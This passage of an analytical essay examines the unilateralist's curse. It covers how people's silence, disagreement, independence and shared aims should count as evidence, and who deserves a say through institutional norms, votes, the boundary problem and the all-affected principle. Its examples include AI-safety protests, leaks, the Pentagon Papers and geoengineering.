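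Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes held back from an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, and people imposed too often. The fear of responsibility reduced this excess only when few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

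One of the games shows how little people respond to the size of the group. Baldava describes it in *Unilateralist*, a simulation written for a Santa Fe Institute course in 2025. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each player gets a private signal pointing to one of the boxes and is told the signal's strength, which is the chance, from 51 to 100 percent, that it is correct. Each player decides in advance how strong a signal for B must be before she will insist on B.

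The simulation approximates Lewis and colleagues' data with a simple formula. When the prize is one cent, players in a group of three require a signal of about 76% on average, very close to the best threshold of about 75%. In a group of 50, they require about 77%, although the best threshold rises to about 97%. Baldava, a student, fitted the formula to other people's results, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the gap between 77% and 97% is too large to be explained by rounding.

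Players' fitted thresholds are also 4.4 points higher when the prize is a dollar than when it is a cent. The best threshold in this game doesn't depend on the stakes, so a group of three playing for a dollar is slightly too cautious. This agrees with Lewis and colleagues' finding that small groups restrain themselves when the stakes are high. A large group playing for a dollar is still much too bold.

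The rules of the game imply that if 50 players didn't adjust for the size of the group, and each opened B once they were 77% confident the prize was there, they would wrongly open it about 93% of the time when the prize was in A. At the best threshold they would do so about 5% of the time, and would seldom miss a prize in B. A big group can do this well because a few members will have nearly certain signals, and the rest can leave the decision to them. In the fifteen-agent example nobody's signal is better than 75%, so the group has no such members to rely on, and the risk never falls below 42%.

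Outside the laboratory, people aren't told how reliable their signals are. A campaigner may feel 97% sure that a blockade will help and be right much less often than that, so a high threshold can select for overconfidence as well as for good information. The scenario studies with AI researchers are also limited, because respondents face no consequences for their answers about an imagined case. A researcher who would lose her job by publishing might be more careful than her answer suggests.

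Fear of responsibility may not always encourage restraint. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, found that people who knew their vote would decide whether a group punished someone were more likely to vote for punishment than people whose vote would not, even when both had the same information about how others had voted. In vignettes, people also held a voter more responsible for going against the group and blocking punishment than for voting with it. In a unilateralist situation, the person who goes against the group is usually the one who acts, but if friends are already planning a protest, it may be the one who argues against it.

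### The bias towards inaction

People who bring up the curse in conversation seldom calculate a threshold. They tend to use a simpler rule, that a person who could do something alone shouldn't do it if others might think it harmful. Critics object that this rule systematically biases a group towards doing nothing. They think people should work out whether the action is good, allow for the curse, and act if it still seems good.

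In the fifteen-agent example, good and bad actions are equally common and the stakes are equal. Agents who follow the simple rule of never acting alone do no harm and no good, so they are wrong in half of all cases. Naive agents, who follow no rule, are wrong 49% of the time. Under these conditions, never acting alone is no better than having no rule, and agents who act on 14.5% of their favourable signals do much better than either.

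A defender of the rule can reply that the stakes are rarely equal, and that a harmful act is often much worse than a missed good one. If a harmful act is twice as bad, each of fifteen agents should act on a favourable signal only about 6% of the time. A harmful act then happens 19% of the time, and the group misses 52% of good ones. If a harmful act is more than three times as bad, everyone should stay silent. But so should a person who was the only one able to act, because being 75% sure is no longer enough. The size of the possible harm justifies inaction here, regardless of how many other people could act.

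The stakes can also favour action. The post gives an example with three agents whose signals are 60% accurate, where withholding a good paper would be nine times as bad as publishing a harmful one. Even if all three signals are unfavourable, there is still a 23% chance that the paper is good, and publishing is justified at anything above 10%.

Part of the disagreement about unilateral action in general is over such judgements about harm. In the comments on the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, one commenter suggests that unilateral action is good until it suddenly isn't, and that technology has entered a fundamentally different phase. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same. A third asks which older technologies let one individual have a massive influence, and can think only of weapons used for assassinations. If the first commenter is right,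 the new technology is a reason for caution even when only one person has it. The curse is a further reason only when several people have it and each decides separately.

People may also keep using the simple rule because its failures are hard to see. If fifteen people each decide against a protest that would have worked, nobody finds out, and often none of them knows that the other fourteen had considered it. But when a protest goes wrong, journalists report it and other campaigners can point to it for years. A community that learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to become more cautious over time, whether or not it was already cautious enough.

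## Whose inaction or disagreement counts as evidence

Reasoning from the decisive case means supposing that everyone else has considered an action and rejected it. This made sense in the fifteen-agent example because every agent had a signal about the paper and all wanted the same outcome. Someone planning a protest or a disclosure knows much less. She can see that nobody has done it yet, and she may have heard a few people object.

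Someone considering an AI safety action may find that others disagree with it or have not taken it themselves. How much this should lower her opinion of the action depends on who they are. Their inaction or disagreement is evidence against the action if they considered it, reached their views independently, are competent to judge it, and share her goals. She might be counting safety insiders (people who work on AI safety or write about it), AI researchers in general, the public, or governments. None of these groups meets all four conditions for every kind of action.

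### Whether they considered it

People can't reject an action that has never occurred to them. Suppose that another person considers the action with probability c. If she does, she judges it correctly with probability p, and she acts if she thinks it good. When the action really is good, she acts with probability cp and stays silent with probability 1 − cp. When it is bad, she acts by mistake with probability c(1 − p) and stays silent with probability 1 − c(1 − p). Her silence therefore multiplies the odds that the action is good by

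(1 − cp) / (1 − c(1 − p)).

The table below shows the effect of ten people's silence when p is 75%. The last column shows how sure an agent should be afterwards if she was 75% sure before.

| Chance that each person considered it | Ten silences divide the odds by | Agent's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59,049 | 0.005% |
| 90% | about 5,900 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 29 | 9% |
| 10% | 1.7 | 64% |
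| 1% | 1.05 | 74% |

If all ten people considered the action, it is almost certainly bad. If each had only a one-in-ten chance of having considered it, the odds that it is good fall to 59% of their former value, and the agent should still think it more likely good than bad.

When c is small, the result depends almost entirely on the average number of people who will have considered the action (the number of people times c). The silence of a million people who each had a one-in-a-million chance of considering it multiplies the odds by 0.61, about the same as the silence of ten people who each had a one-in-ten chance. Most people in San Francisco could stand outside OpenAI's office, but their not doing so is very weak evidence about blockades.

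These figures assume that each person comes to the idea separately. Often an idea reaches a whole circle at once, through a news story or a post that everyone reads. If it is equally likely that all ten people considered the action and that none did, their silence lowers the odds that the action is good by only about 5%. If all ten had considered it, there would have been at least a 94% chance of one acting, even if it was a bad idea. So the most likely explanation for their silence is that none of them had thought of it.

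People also hold back from actions they think are good. Someone may believe that a blockade would help but not want to go to jail, or be willing to leak a document but not have it. So c is better understood as the chance that a person would have acted if she had judged the action good. Bostrom and colleagues write that most of Daniel Ellsberg's peers with the same security clearance "presumably did not believe" that leaking the Pentagon Papers would serve the common good. Their silence is weak evidence for this, because some may never have read the papers, and others may have agreed with him but feared prison.

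A norm against acting alone has the same effect. If people act on only a fraction *a* of their favourable judgements, *ca* replaces *c* in the formula. In the fifteen-agent equilibrium *a* was 14.5%, which is why each silence lowered the odds by only 7.5%. If the norm stops everyone in a group from acting alone, *a* is zero and the formula gives exactly 1, so the agent learns nothing about the action's value from their silence. A critic who asks safety insiders never to act alone therefore can't also cite their inaction as evidence that a particular action is unwise, since they would have been inactive either way.

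A stated objection is much better evidence than silence, because the person who makes it has considered the action. If she is right 75% of the time, her objection divides the odds that the action is good by three. About 21 silent people, each with a one-in-ten chance of having considered the action, would provide the same evidence. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends that an organisation with a new plan ask whether others have probably had the same idea already and, if they have, why it hasn't heard of anyone acting on it. The first answer gives an estimate of c, the chance that a silent person has considered the action. The second may reveal a drawback that the organisation missed, or that the others were only short of money.

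Safety insiders have probably considered most of the actions discussed here, but the curse is well known among them and some hold back because of it. AI researchers decide whether to publish or release their work as part of their jobs, so their restraint in doing so may reflect a judgement, but most of them have probably never thought about picketing. The public has considered very few of these actions. A government sometimes makes an explicit decision, as the nuclear powers did when they kept the design of the hydrogen bomb secret, but a parliament that has passed no law on AI may not have got round to it.

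### Whether they judged separately

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats on a logic exam by looking at the papers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. The student should go with the majority unless she saw Chad copy from Beth, in which case there is only one independent answer on each side.

People can make the same mistakes without copying each other. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, and a woman called Dawn tells it from the way it moves its head. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. When Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an onlooker should think both answers equally likely, because the millions all make the same mistakes on the same birds, even though they may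 never have met and may each have discovered the method separately.

For numerical estimates, the loss of information is easy to calculate. Let n people each estimate an action's value, with errors of variance σ² and an average correlation r between any two people's errors. The variance of their average estimate is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If their errors were independent, m people would have an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgements:

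m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation r of 0.3, a hundred people count as about 3.3 independent people, and another 900 of the same sort add almost nothing. No group can count as more than 1/r. The formula is only a rough guide to yes-or-no verdicts, but if ten people who all rejected an action count as 2.7, they divide the odds by about 20 instead of 59,049.

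The r in the formula is a correlation between errors, and agreement alone doesn't show that it is high. As Barnett points out, two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two thirds of the time because both are usually right. Their judgements are independent if, given the true answer, learning what one of them thinks doesn't change the chance that the other is right.

A commenter on an online essay defending unilateral action argues that, when applying the curse, people who take their opinion from the same source should count as one judgement. In their example, 90% of a population belong to one religion and take their opinion from a single guru. The other 10% follow many different gurus, and all agree that the first guru is wrong. Someone who only counts people will call the majority's action multilateral and the minority's unilateral. But in a population of a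 hundred, the ninety followers count as one judgement and the ten dissenters could count as ten. If each independent source is right 75% of the time, the odds are nearly 20,000 to one in favour of the dissenters.

Philosophers who disagree about much else agree that copied opinions shouldn't count twice. Barnett quotes Adam Elga, who calls the principle "completely uncontroversial", and Thomas Kelly, who writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Jennifer Lackey disputes it, arguing that someone who relies on another person's opinion may still have checked the reasoning, or at least whether that person is reliable, which gives an outsider more evidence. If Chad copied blindly, Lackey would say that he is less rational than his classmates and can be ignored for that reason, without any rule about dependence.

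Barnett replies that the chicken-sexers are all equally rational and that how many of them there are still doesn't matter. His own test is whether one could have predicted an opinion. Chad's agreement with Beth adds something if he might have found a mistake in her answer, but not if he was certain to end up with it. Suppose that Beth is right five times out of six, and that Chad copies her answer but finds half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. Her answer alone deserves 83% confidence. If Chad keeps it after checking, it deserves 91%. It would deserve 96% if he had solved the problem himself with the same accuracy as Beth and reached the same answer. Lackey is therefore right that checking matters, and we can use Barnett's test to work out how much.

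The test helps someone decide whose objections to count. If she could have guessed that a forum's regular readers would oppose her protest once she heard that its best-known writer did, their objections and the writer's count as one. An objection from someone she expected to support the protest deserves much more attention. Even a reliable person's opinion can add no new evidence. In one of Barnett's variations, Dawn asks three friends and adopts the majority's answer, so anyone who already knows what the three think learns nothing from her. The same is true of a newcomer to AI safety who reads several prominent people and sides with most of them.

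Safety insiders read many of the same texts and often talk to each other, so r may be fairly high among them, though the 0.3 used here is only an illustration. AI researchers are a larger and more varied group, but people trained in the same place can share a view without noticing why. The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it, and he couldn't believe this was an accident. Millions of members of the public may have formed their view of a protest from one video. Governments sometimes copy each other's policies, and allies share intelligence.

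Consulting a different circle is therefore usually better than consulting more people from the same one. A hundred people whose judgements have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3.26 independent judgements, and adding a hundred more from the same circle raises the total only to 3.29. If the second hundred come from another circle, just as closely correlated among themselves but not with the first, the total doubles to about 6.5.

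Correlated errors also weaken the curse itself. If ten agents always make the same mistake, they are no more likely to do something harmful than one agent is. With the error distribution Bostrom and colleagues use and a true value of −1, the chance that at least one of the ten acts is 15.9% if their errors are identical, compared with 82.2% if their errors are independent. So people who think alike need less extra caution on account of their numbers, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right.

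The same commenter sees a difficulty for anyone who worries about the curse. A group gets independent judgements only if its members seriously consider that the group may be wrong, and pressure to conform discourages this. The commenter proposes that people develop their own views of the world, then combine many such views when they choose important actions. This is close to Bostrom and colleagues' advice to comply in action and defy in thought. That advice is hard to follow, because someone who argues openly for a blockade may look to her friends as if she is about to start one.

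### Whether they know enough to judge

In philosophy, an epistemic peer is someone as well informed as oneself and as likely to be right on a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between being equally likely to be right before the other person's view is known and being equally likely to be right if the two disagree. A person who is very sure about global warming might think a friend she otherwise trusts completely is as likely as she is to judge the question correctly, because she fully expects the friend to agree with her. She might still think that if they disagreed, the friend would probably be wrong.

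The second judgement is the one that matters for the curse, because the agent is asking what to make of a disagreement. The encyclopedia gives the example of two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to maths problems. When they do, Janice is right 40% of the time, Danny is right 40% of the time, and both are wrong the other 20%. If Danny hears that Janice has a different answer to the next problem, he has no reason to prefer his own.

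On the equal weight view, Danny should give Janice's opinion as much weight as his own. If one peer is 70% confident of a claim and the other is 30% confident, both should move to 50%. On steadfast views, a person may keep her opinion in at least some such cases. Peter van Inwagen argues for this by saying that people often have evidence they can't fully share, such as an insight or an experience. Defenders of the equal weight view answer that the other person has private evidence too. Richard Feldman imagines two people with good eyesight looking out of the same window. One sees the dean standing on the grass, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share her visual experience with the other, but each should become much less sure of what she saw.

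Both arguments apply to a worried employee at an AI company. If she has seen test results that the public hasn't, the public's lack of alarm is hardly evidence that she is wrong. If colleagues saw the same results and weren't alarmed, that is stronger evidence, and they may know something about how the company ran the tests that she doesn't.

An objection from someone who isn't quite a peer is still evidence. It multiplies the odds that the action is good by the chance that she would reject a good action, divided by the chance that she would reject a bad one. This factor is one third for someone who is right 75% of the time and two thirds for someone who is right 60% of the time. Nearly three independent objectors who are right 60% of the time therefore provide as much evidence as one who is right 75% of the time. If members of the public were right only 51% of the time, it would take about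 27 of them.

An objection from someone who objects to nearly everything is weak evidence that an action is bad. Suppose a cautious adviser rejects 95% of bad actions and 90% of good ones. She is easy to mistake for a good judge because she almost never approves anything harmful, but her "no" lowers the odds that an action is good by only about 5%. Her "yes" would double them. Objections from a security office that refuses nearly every request to publish, or from a commentator who condemns every protest, are weak evidence for the same reason.

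These calculations take p as given, but p is hardest to estimate when people disagree about many other things. Barnett distinguishes peers who are equally likely to be accurate from peers who are equally likely to be rational. For example, a student who regularly makes two mistakes that cancel out may score as well as one who makes none. Someone counting objections needs to know how accurate the objectors are, but in AI safety she seldom has anything like exam results to measure this.

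In Elga's example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is clever and well informed. But they have also discussed whether people have souls, what doctors owe to terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion if they disagree, and doesn't regard her as a peer on that subject. Elga concludes that on many controversial subjects, the people someone counts as peers will tend to be those who already agree with her.

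People who disagree about AI often disagree about many related questions too. A safety insider who thinks a halt to AI development is urgent and an AI researcher who thinks it absurd probably also disagree about how quickly AI will improve, whether its developers can control it, and how much past warnings about technology should count. Each can see the other as capable but wrong about all these questions. On Elga's account, neither has to treat the other as a peer, and if the researcher has seemed wrong to the insider often enough, the researcher's disagreement could even make the insider more confident, and vice versa.

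One objection is that this lets anyone disqualify her opponents. Many philosophers accept a principle of independence meant to prevent this, under which a reason for discounting someone's opinion must not depend on the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of reasoning the principle forbids, where someone decides that a person she took for a peer can't be one, simply because they disagree. Elga accepts the principle. Ann's reason for discounting Beth isn't Beth's view on abortion, and Ann may still have to move her own view a good deal towards that of a friend who differs from her on only a few related points. Elga also thinks that everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind.

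But the critic can ask why Ann may take her own side on the allied questions, which are just as disputed. Elga answers that if she set all of those aside too, she would have too little of her outlook left to form a definite opinion of Beth's judgement, and so would have no reason to defer to her. The encyclopedia's suggestion is less favourable to Ann. Two people are rarely equally good judges, but often they don't know which of them is better placed to judge, and it seems plausible that they should then respond as peers would.

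The encyclopedia's suggestion seems the better guide for a person deciding whether to act alone. If she excludes everyone who disagrees with her about AI, only people who share her views are left to object, and she will conclude that hardly anyone competent opposes her.

She can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the dispute. Alvin Goldman listed five things a novice can use to decide which experts to trust: how well they argue against each other, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Credentials and agreement favour established AI researchers on technical questions. Interests count against some of these researchers, since many work for the companies in question, but a campaigner whose standing depends on her cause has interests too. Track records would be the fairest test, but a good record of predicting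 what AI systems will do doesn't show that someone knows much about campaigns.

This last point suggests dividing the question up. Whether a blockade is a good idea depends partly on how dangerous the company's work is, which AI researchers and safety insiders know most about. It also depends on whether the blockade would delay the work, how the police would respond and whether commuters would turn against the cause. An organiser with experience of other movements can judge those things better, and the commuters probably know best what annoys them. Whether a research result would help an attacker is a question for a security specialist, possibly one in government. Two people who disagree hopelessly about the risk from AI can still be peers on most of these smaller questions, so that disagreement doesn't justify either of them in ignoring the other on all of them.

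### Whether they want the same thing

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, every agent wants to do X if and only if X serves the common good, and they all agree on what the common good is. Another comment on the essay in defence of unilateral action argues that if people have different values, or incentives they aren't aware of, it no longer follows that the action will happen more often than it should. The commenter thinks the model doesn't apply to Galileo or the Pentagon Papers, because the Church didn't share the commenter's ethical views and most of the people who chose not to leak the papers had been involved in what the papers revealed.

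The commenter finds the argument strongest within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, because a similar idea of the common good attracted most of its members. But members also feel some pressure to assume that the others are acting in good faith, which could lead them to overestimate how far their aims agree.

The effect of different aims is a matter of degree. Suppose that an action which is good by a campaigner's standards is also good by another person's with probability s, and that the same holds for bad actions. If the other person judges correctly by her own standards with probability p, the chance that her verdict is correct by the campaigner's standards is

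q = sp + (1 − s)(1 − p).

With p at 75% and identical aims, q is 75%, and a "no" lowers the odds by two thirds. If s is also 75%, q falls to 62.5%, and a "no" lowers the odds by 40%. If the person's aims are unrelated to the campaigner's, s is 50% and so is q, however competent she is, and her opinion is no evidence about what the campaigner cares about.

Below a half, a well-informed objection becomes a mild reason to go ahead. If a company's managers want the opposite of what a campaigner wants, their alarm about her plan may mean it would work. This reasoning is risky because few conflicts are that complete. The managers and the campaigner may both want nobody to get hurt outside the office, so she should take their warnings about injuries seriously.

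People easily mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in aims. An AI researcher who opposes a halt may care more than a campaigner for one does about the diseases AI could help cure, or he may share the campaigner's aims but think a catastrophe very unlikely. One way to find out is to ask whether he would still object if he shared the campaigner's estimate of the danger. His opinion is evidence if he would drop his objection, because the two then disagree about facts. If he would still object, they have different aims, and evidence about AI won't resolve their disagreement.

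The governments that kept the hydrogen bomb's design secret had made a real judgement, but they also had their own interests in secrecy. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff of *The Progressive* believed that secrecy was prolonging the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite whom the public couldn't properly scrutinise, and that ending the secrecy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb. A nuclear power has an obvious interest in keeping its weapons rare, and its officials have an interest in avoiding scrutiny. The agreement of four governments was therefore weaker evidence about the common good than the agreement of four disinterested experts would have been, though the officials did know more than the magazine about what a bomb could do.

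When people have no aims in common, the probability that someone will act still rises with the size of the group, but there is no shared standard by which they would all regard the action as a mistake. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats the curse as a special case of a broader problem, in which one person's action harms others without their consent. Such harms, which economists call negative externalities, are a reason for restraint even if the people harmed are poor judges of the action's overall value. But the remedies for the curse may not help. For example, asking what an action is worth given that everyone else has rejected it makes little sense if they rejected it only because it would cost them money.

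Bargaining can still work. In one example from *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, one organisation wants to start an AI rights movement, another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own. Both would prefer patient technical work on policy to having the two campaigns run at once, so they can agree on the technical work. These organisations share an ultimate goal, but the bargain depends only on how they rank the options, so opponents could strike a similar one. Someone can also agree to drop a plan if the alternative is improved, or give up acting alone now in return for getting her way on something else later.

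A bargain works only if each party can keep its side. A government or a company can make a promise on behalf of its staff, but no organisation can make one on behalf of the public or all safety insiders. If a company offers to publish its safety tests in exchange for an end to blockades, the group that accepts can't stop a different group from blocking the doors. When more people can act alone, a company gains less from a deal with any one of them.

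### Shared aims and shared mistakes

An agent who wants advisers with the same aims will usually look among people like herself. Safety insiders mostly want to prevent AI from doing great harm and have thought about how to do it, but for the same reasons they have read similar arguments and may share blind spots. A broader group will make more varied mistakes but will also include people who care more about jobs, profits or national power than about the risks that worry her.

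Asking more people doesn't remove this difference in aims. If most of the public values cheap medical advice from AI more than the campaigner does, the average of a million opinions will still reflect that difference. From her point of view, a difference in values shared by a whole group works like a correlated error, which averaging doesn't cancel out.

Even a small difference in aims can make outsiders a worse guide than insiders. For example, a hundred insiders might have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, while a hundred outsiders have errors that are typically twice as large but have a correlation of only 0.05. If both groups want exactly what the agent wants, the outsiders' average opinion is the better guide, with an error variance of 0.24 against 0.31. But if the outsiders' aims differ from the agent's in a way that shifts their average opinion by an unknown amount,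 typically more than about a quarter of one insider's usual error, the insiders' average becomes the better guide.

She can consult both groups, though. After she has heard a hundred insiders, another hundred would add only 0.04 of a judgement on the same figures, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Ten outsiders would add 1.7 judgements, even though each is a much worse judge, provided they want the same outcome and their mistakes are unrelated to the insiders'. So the minority who wanted to blockade OpenAI in the critic's example would probably have learned more from a few union organisers worried about AI than from the rest of LessWrong.

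## Who should have a say besides those able to act

The union organisers might give the would-be blockaders good advice, but that doesn't entitle anyone to a vote. People who "comply in action" are giving up a decision, and they need to know who should make it instead. Bostrom and colleagues offer three norms for this: one leaves the decision to existing institutions, and the other two leave it to a majority, real or imagined, of the people able to act.

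### Three norms

Someone who follows the institutional norm defers to laws and customs wherever the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. In the early 2000s, some people thought two published studies could help others make biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for information that is especially easy to misuse, and to take outside advice on whether to publish it. No law required this, but an editor who followed the procedure no longer decided alone. The norm is easier to spread because people often already accept such institutions.

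If no institution is suitable, the agents can hold a majority vote among everyone able to undertake the initiative, accept the result and urge others to accept it. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so a wildly optimistic agent has no more influence than a mildly optimistic one. Voting also reduces biases that the agents don't all share. But to vote, the agents have to find each other and be able to talk.

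If the agents can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if she thinks a majority would approve. But she may overestimate how much others agree with her. Suppose there are five agents, the initiative's true value is −1, errors are distributed as before, and the typical opinion among those able to act is also −1. If every agent knows this, nobody acts. If each assumes that everyone shares her opinion, the imagined vote changes nothing, and at least one acts 57.8% of the time. If each places the typical opinion halfway between her own estimate and −1, she expects to win the vote only when her estimate is above 1, and the risk falls to 10.9%. So an imagined vote can reduce the risk substantially even when agents misjudge others' opinions, as long as the optimists realise that they are unusually optimistic.

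Bostrom and colleagues would combine the norms, depending on which laws exist and how easily people can communicate. They allow that another voting rule may work better than a simple majority, and they are less sure who should vote.

### Who gets a vote

In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, three agents could undertake an initiative, and two of them favour it. The initiative would also affect millions of other people, almost all of whom think it would do more harm than good. It would pass a vote among the three but lose overwhelmingly if everyone affected could vote. Bostrom and colleagues think the wider vote might seem morally preferable.

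The wider vote practically replaces the three agents, since their votes no longer make any difference. Whether the decision improves depends on how well the millions judge. If 10,001 voters are each right only 51% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, slightly more often than a majority in the original five-agent example. If each is right only 49% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone above some threshold of competence, which would guard against an electorate that is usually wrong but could exclude many of the people affected.

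A vote among those able to act can also leave out the people who thought worst of the action. Suppose a hundred laboratories each consider developing a technique with a true value of −1, and only the sixteen or so that estimate its value above zero develop it. If nothing changes their minds, all of them will vote to use it, although the original hundred would have rejected it by about 84 to 16. A staff vote at an AI company could go wrong in the same way, because engineers who think its work too dangerous may have left or never applied. Including them would be fairer, but it is hard to find people who turned down a job, and harder to tell who did so for that reason.

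Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding some people who are able to act. In their example, four of the five nations that could carry out a geoengineering project agree to vote on it and accept the result. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Counting its vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others without giving up any freedom of its own, and excluding it might encourage nations to accept such votes in future. If the fifth votes in favour, the project needs only two votes from the other four, instead of the three it would need if they voted alone. Since the fifth will go ahead either way, the vote can settle only whether the others approve or take part. An AI company would put its rivals in the same position if it wanted to vote on an industry-wide pause but had already announced that it would keep training.

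Bostrom and colleagues defend limiting the say to people able to act only by saying that this group is, in many cases, relatively easy to identify. That is true of the twenty nations in their sulphate example, and perhaps of the companies that can train the most advanced AI models. But the people who might find and publish a way around a model's safeguards are hard to identify, because they could be students or hobbyists anywhere. An employee who is thinking of leaking a document may not know which colleagues have seen it, and asking them could expose her. A much wider electorate is sometimes easier to identify than the group able to act. Nobody can poll the potential leakers, but democracies keep lists of their voters, and pollsters can ask a sample of them about AI.

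### The Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg's case shows how much can depend on who gets a vote. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. If he had imagined a vote among everyone cleared to read them, most of whom presumably opposed a leak, he would have had to conclude that he should keep them secret. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this might seem the wrong result, but suggest that the principle of conformity may avoid it if the voters can include people who were unable to leak anything, many of whom might have supported the leak.

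One good reason for a wider vote here, whether or not we like the result, is that some of the people with clearance had probably taken part in what the papers revealed, and people shouldn't be the only judges of whether to expose their own conduct. The same reason would apply to managers at an AI company who had hidden a failed safety test.

But the outsiders hadn't read the papers, and Ellsberg couldn't let them do so without leaking the papers. He would have had to imagine how they would vote if they knew what he knew, and a leaker is likely to imagine that they would agree with him. He would also have had to decide whether to count only Americans or the Vietnamese too, who had at least as much at stake.

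Giving more people a say doesn't always help dissidents. A vote of the whole public might have favoured Ellsberg but stopped many of the mavericks whose initiatives people now regard as progress. Someone who widens the group for Ellsberg but narrows it for an unpopular scientist is probably using the principle to defend a view she reached on other grounds.

A wide electorate does restrict what people may do if they apply it consistently. For example, one rule gives a vote to everyone affected by a secret and counts the vote they would cast if they understood it. This rule would probably have allowed Ellsberg to leak the Pentagon Papers, but it would probably forbid scientists who accidentally made airborne HIV from publishing, because most people would not want to risk their lives for a better chance of developing defences. Widening the electorate therefore saves the principle only if people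 choose the electorate before they know how it would vote.

### Voting on who votes

Political theorists call the choice of an electorate the boundary problem. An Irish nationalist and a unionist can both be committed democrats and still disagree about who should decide Northern Ireland's future: voters there, voters across the United Kingdom, or voters in the Republic of Ireland as well. A referendum on who should vote would raise the same problem, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in it, and so on without end. In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about who belongs in the electorate.

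Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that "democracy" can mean an ideal of how to distribute power or a practical method of making decisions. Whatever ideal justifies the method can define the electorate, so the method doesn't have to. The ideal doesn't require a vote on who is affected by a decision either, since people can work that out from evidence and a theory of what counts as an interest. Arrhenius also thought the regress would end once everybody was included, but later withdrew that claim in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, because nothing guarantees that each new vote would involve more people than the last.

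Those able to act are easy to identify, which makes them a practical electorate but does not entitle them to decide. A vote among them is therefore a defensible substitute for a wider vote when the two would probably agree, but a poor one when three agents face millions of people who are known to disagree with them.

Arrhenius favours the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have some influence over it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, introduce the idea with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. This makes the climate milder in some countries and storms worse in others. One country sends soldiers to stop him because it has no democratic way to influence what happens in Texas. Under the principle, everyone in the world should have a say. According to Fung and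 Gray, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them.

Critics think that this reaches too far. David Miller also finds it circular, because who is affected seems to depend on which option wins. Arrhenius answers that if one policy would cost a group ten units of welfare and the other would leave it alone, the group has ten units at stake whichever policy wins. He would include only people with something at stake, or adjust each person's influence to the probability that a decision will affect her, so that most people would have almost no influence over most decisions. This keeps the electorate small when a town reorganises its buses, but it narrows the electorate much less when an AI company releases a model with a small chance of causing a global catastrophe, because each of the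 billions of people alive then has a small stake.

Future people would have a stake too. They can't take part, though Arrhenius mentions that proxies could represent them. *Defining the demos* (2012) objects to the all-affected approach because only agents can vote, and not everyone with interests is an agent. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* uses the problem of future generations to look for the point at which adding up interests must give way to finding the right answer. An imagined vote gets around future people's absence too easily. A campaigner who thinks she is preventing extinction can imagine far more future voters than there are people alive, all on her side, and a developer can imagine as many who are grateful for the diseases its models cured.

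People can have a say without having a vote. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that the woman can have a veto while the suitors are free to plead with her. Fung and Gray mention weaker kinds of influence, such as a right to speak at a council meeting or a rule that decision makers must review their effects on other people. They also describe a modest use of the all-affected principle, which treats harm to people who had no influence as a reason to look more closely. A developer might owe the public a hearing before it releases a model, even if it doesn't owe them a vote. An organiser might have a duty to commuters to consider how an action would affect ambulances.

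In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin also separates the question of who should vote from whether to hold a vote at all. The commuters may have as good a claim as anyone to vote on blockades, but it doesn't follow that a blockade requires a vote first.

### A vote on geoengineering

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) shows that voting can do a great deal to govern geoengineering once someone has decided who takes part. Weitzman estimates that a sunshade of reflective particles would cost around eight billion dollars a year, which one determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. He calls this a free-driver problem, because whichever country wants the most geoengineering can impose it on the rest. Cutting emissions has a free-rider problem instead, because each country would like the others to pay.

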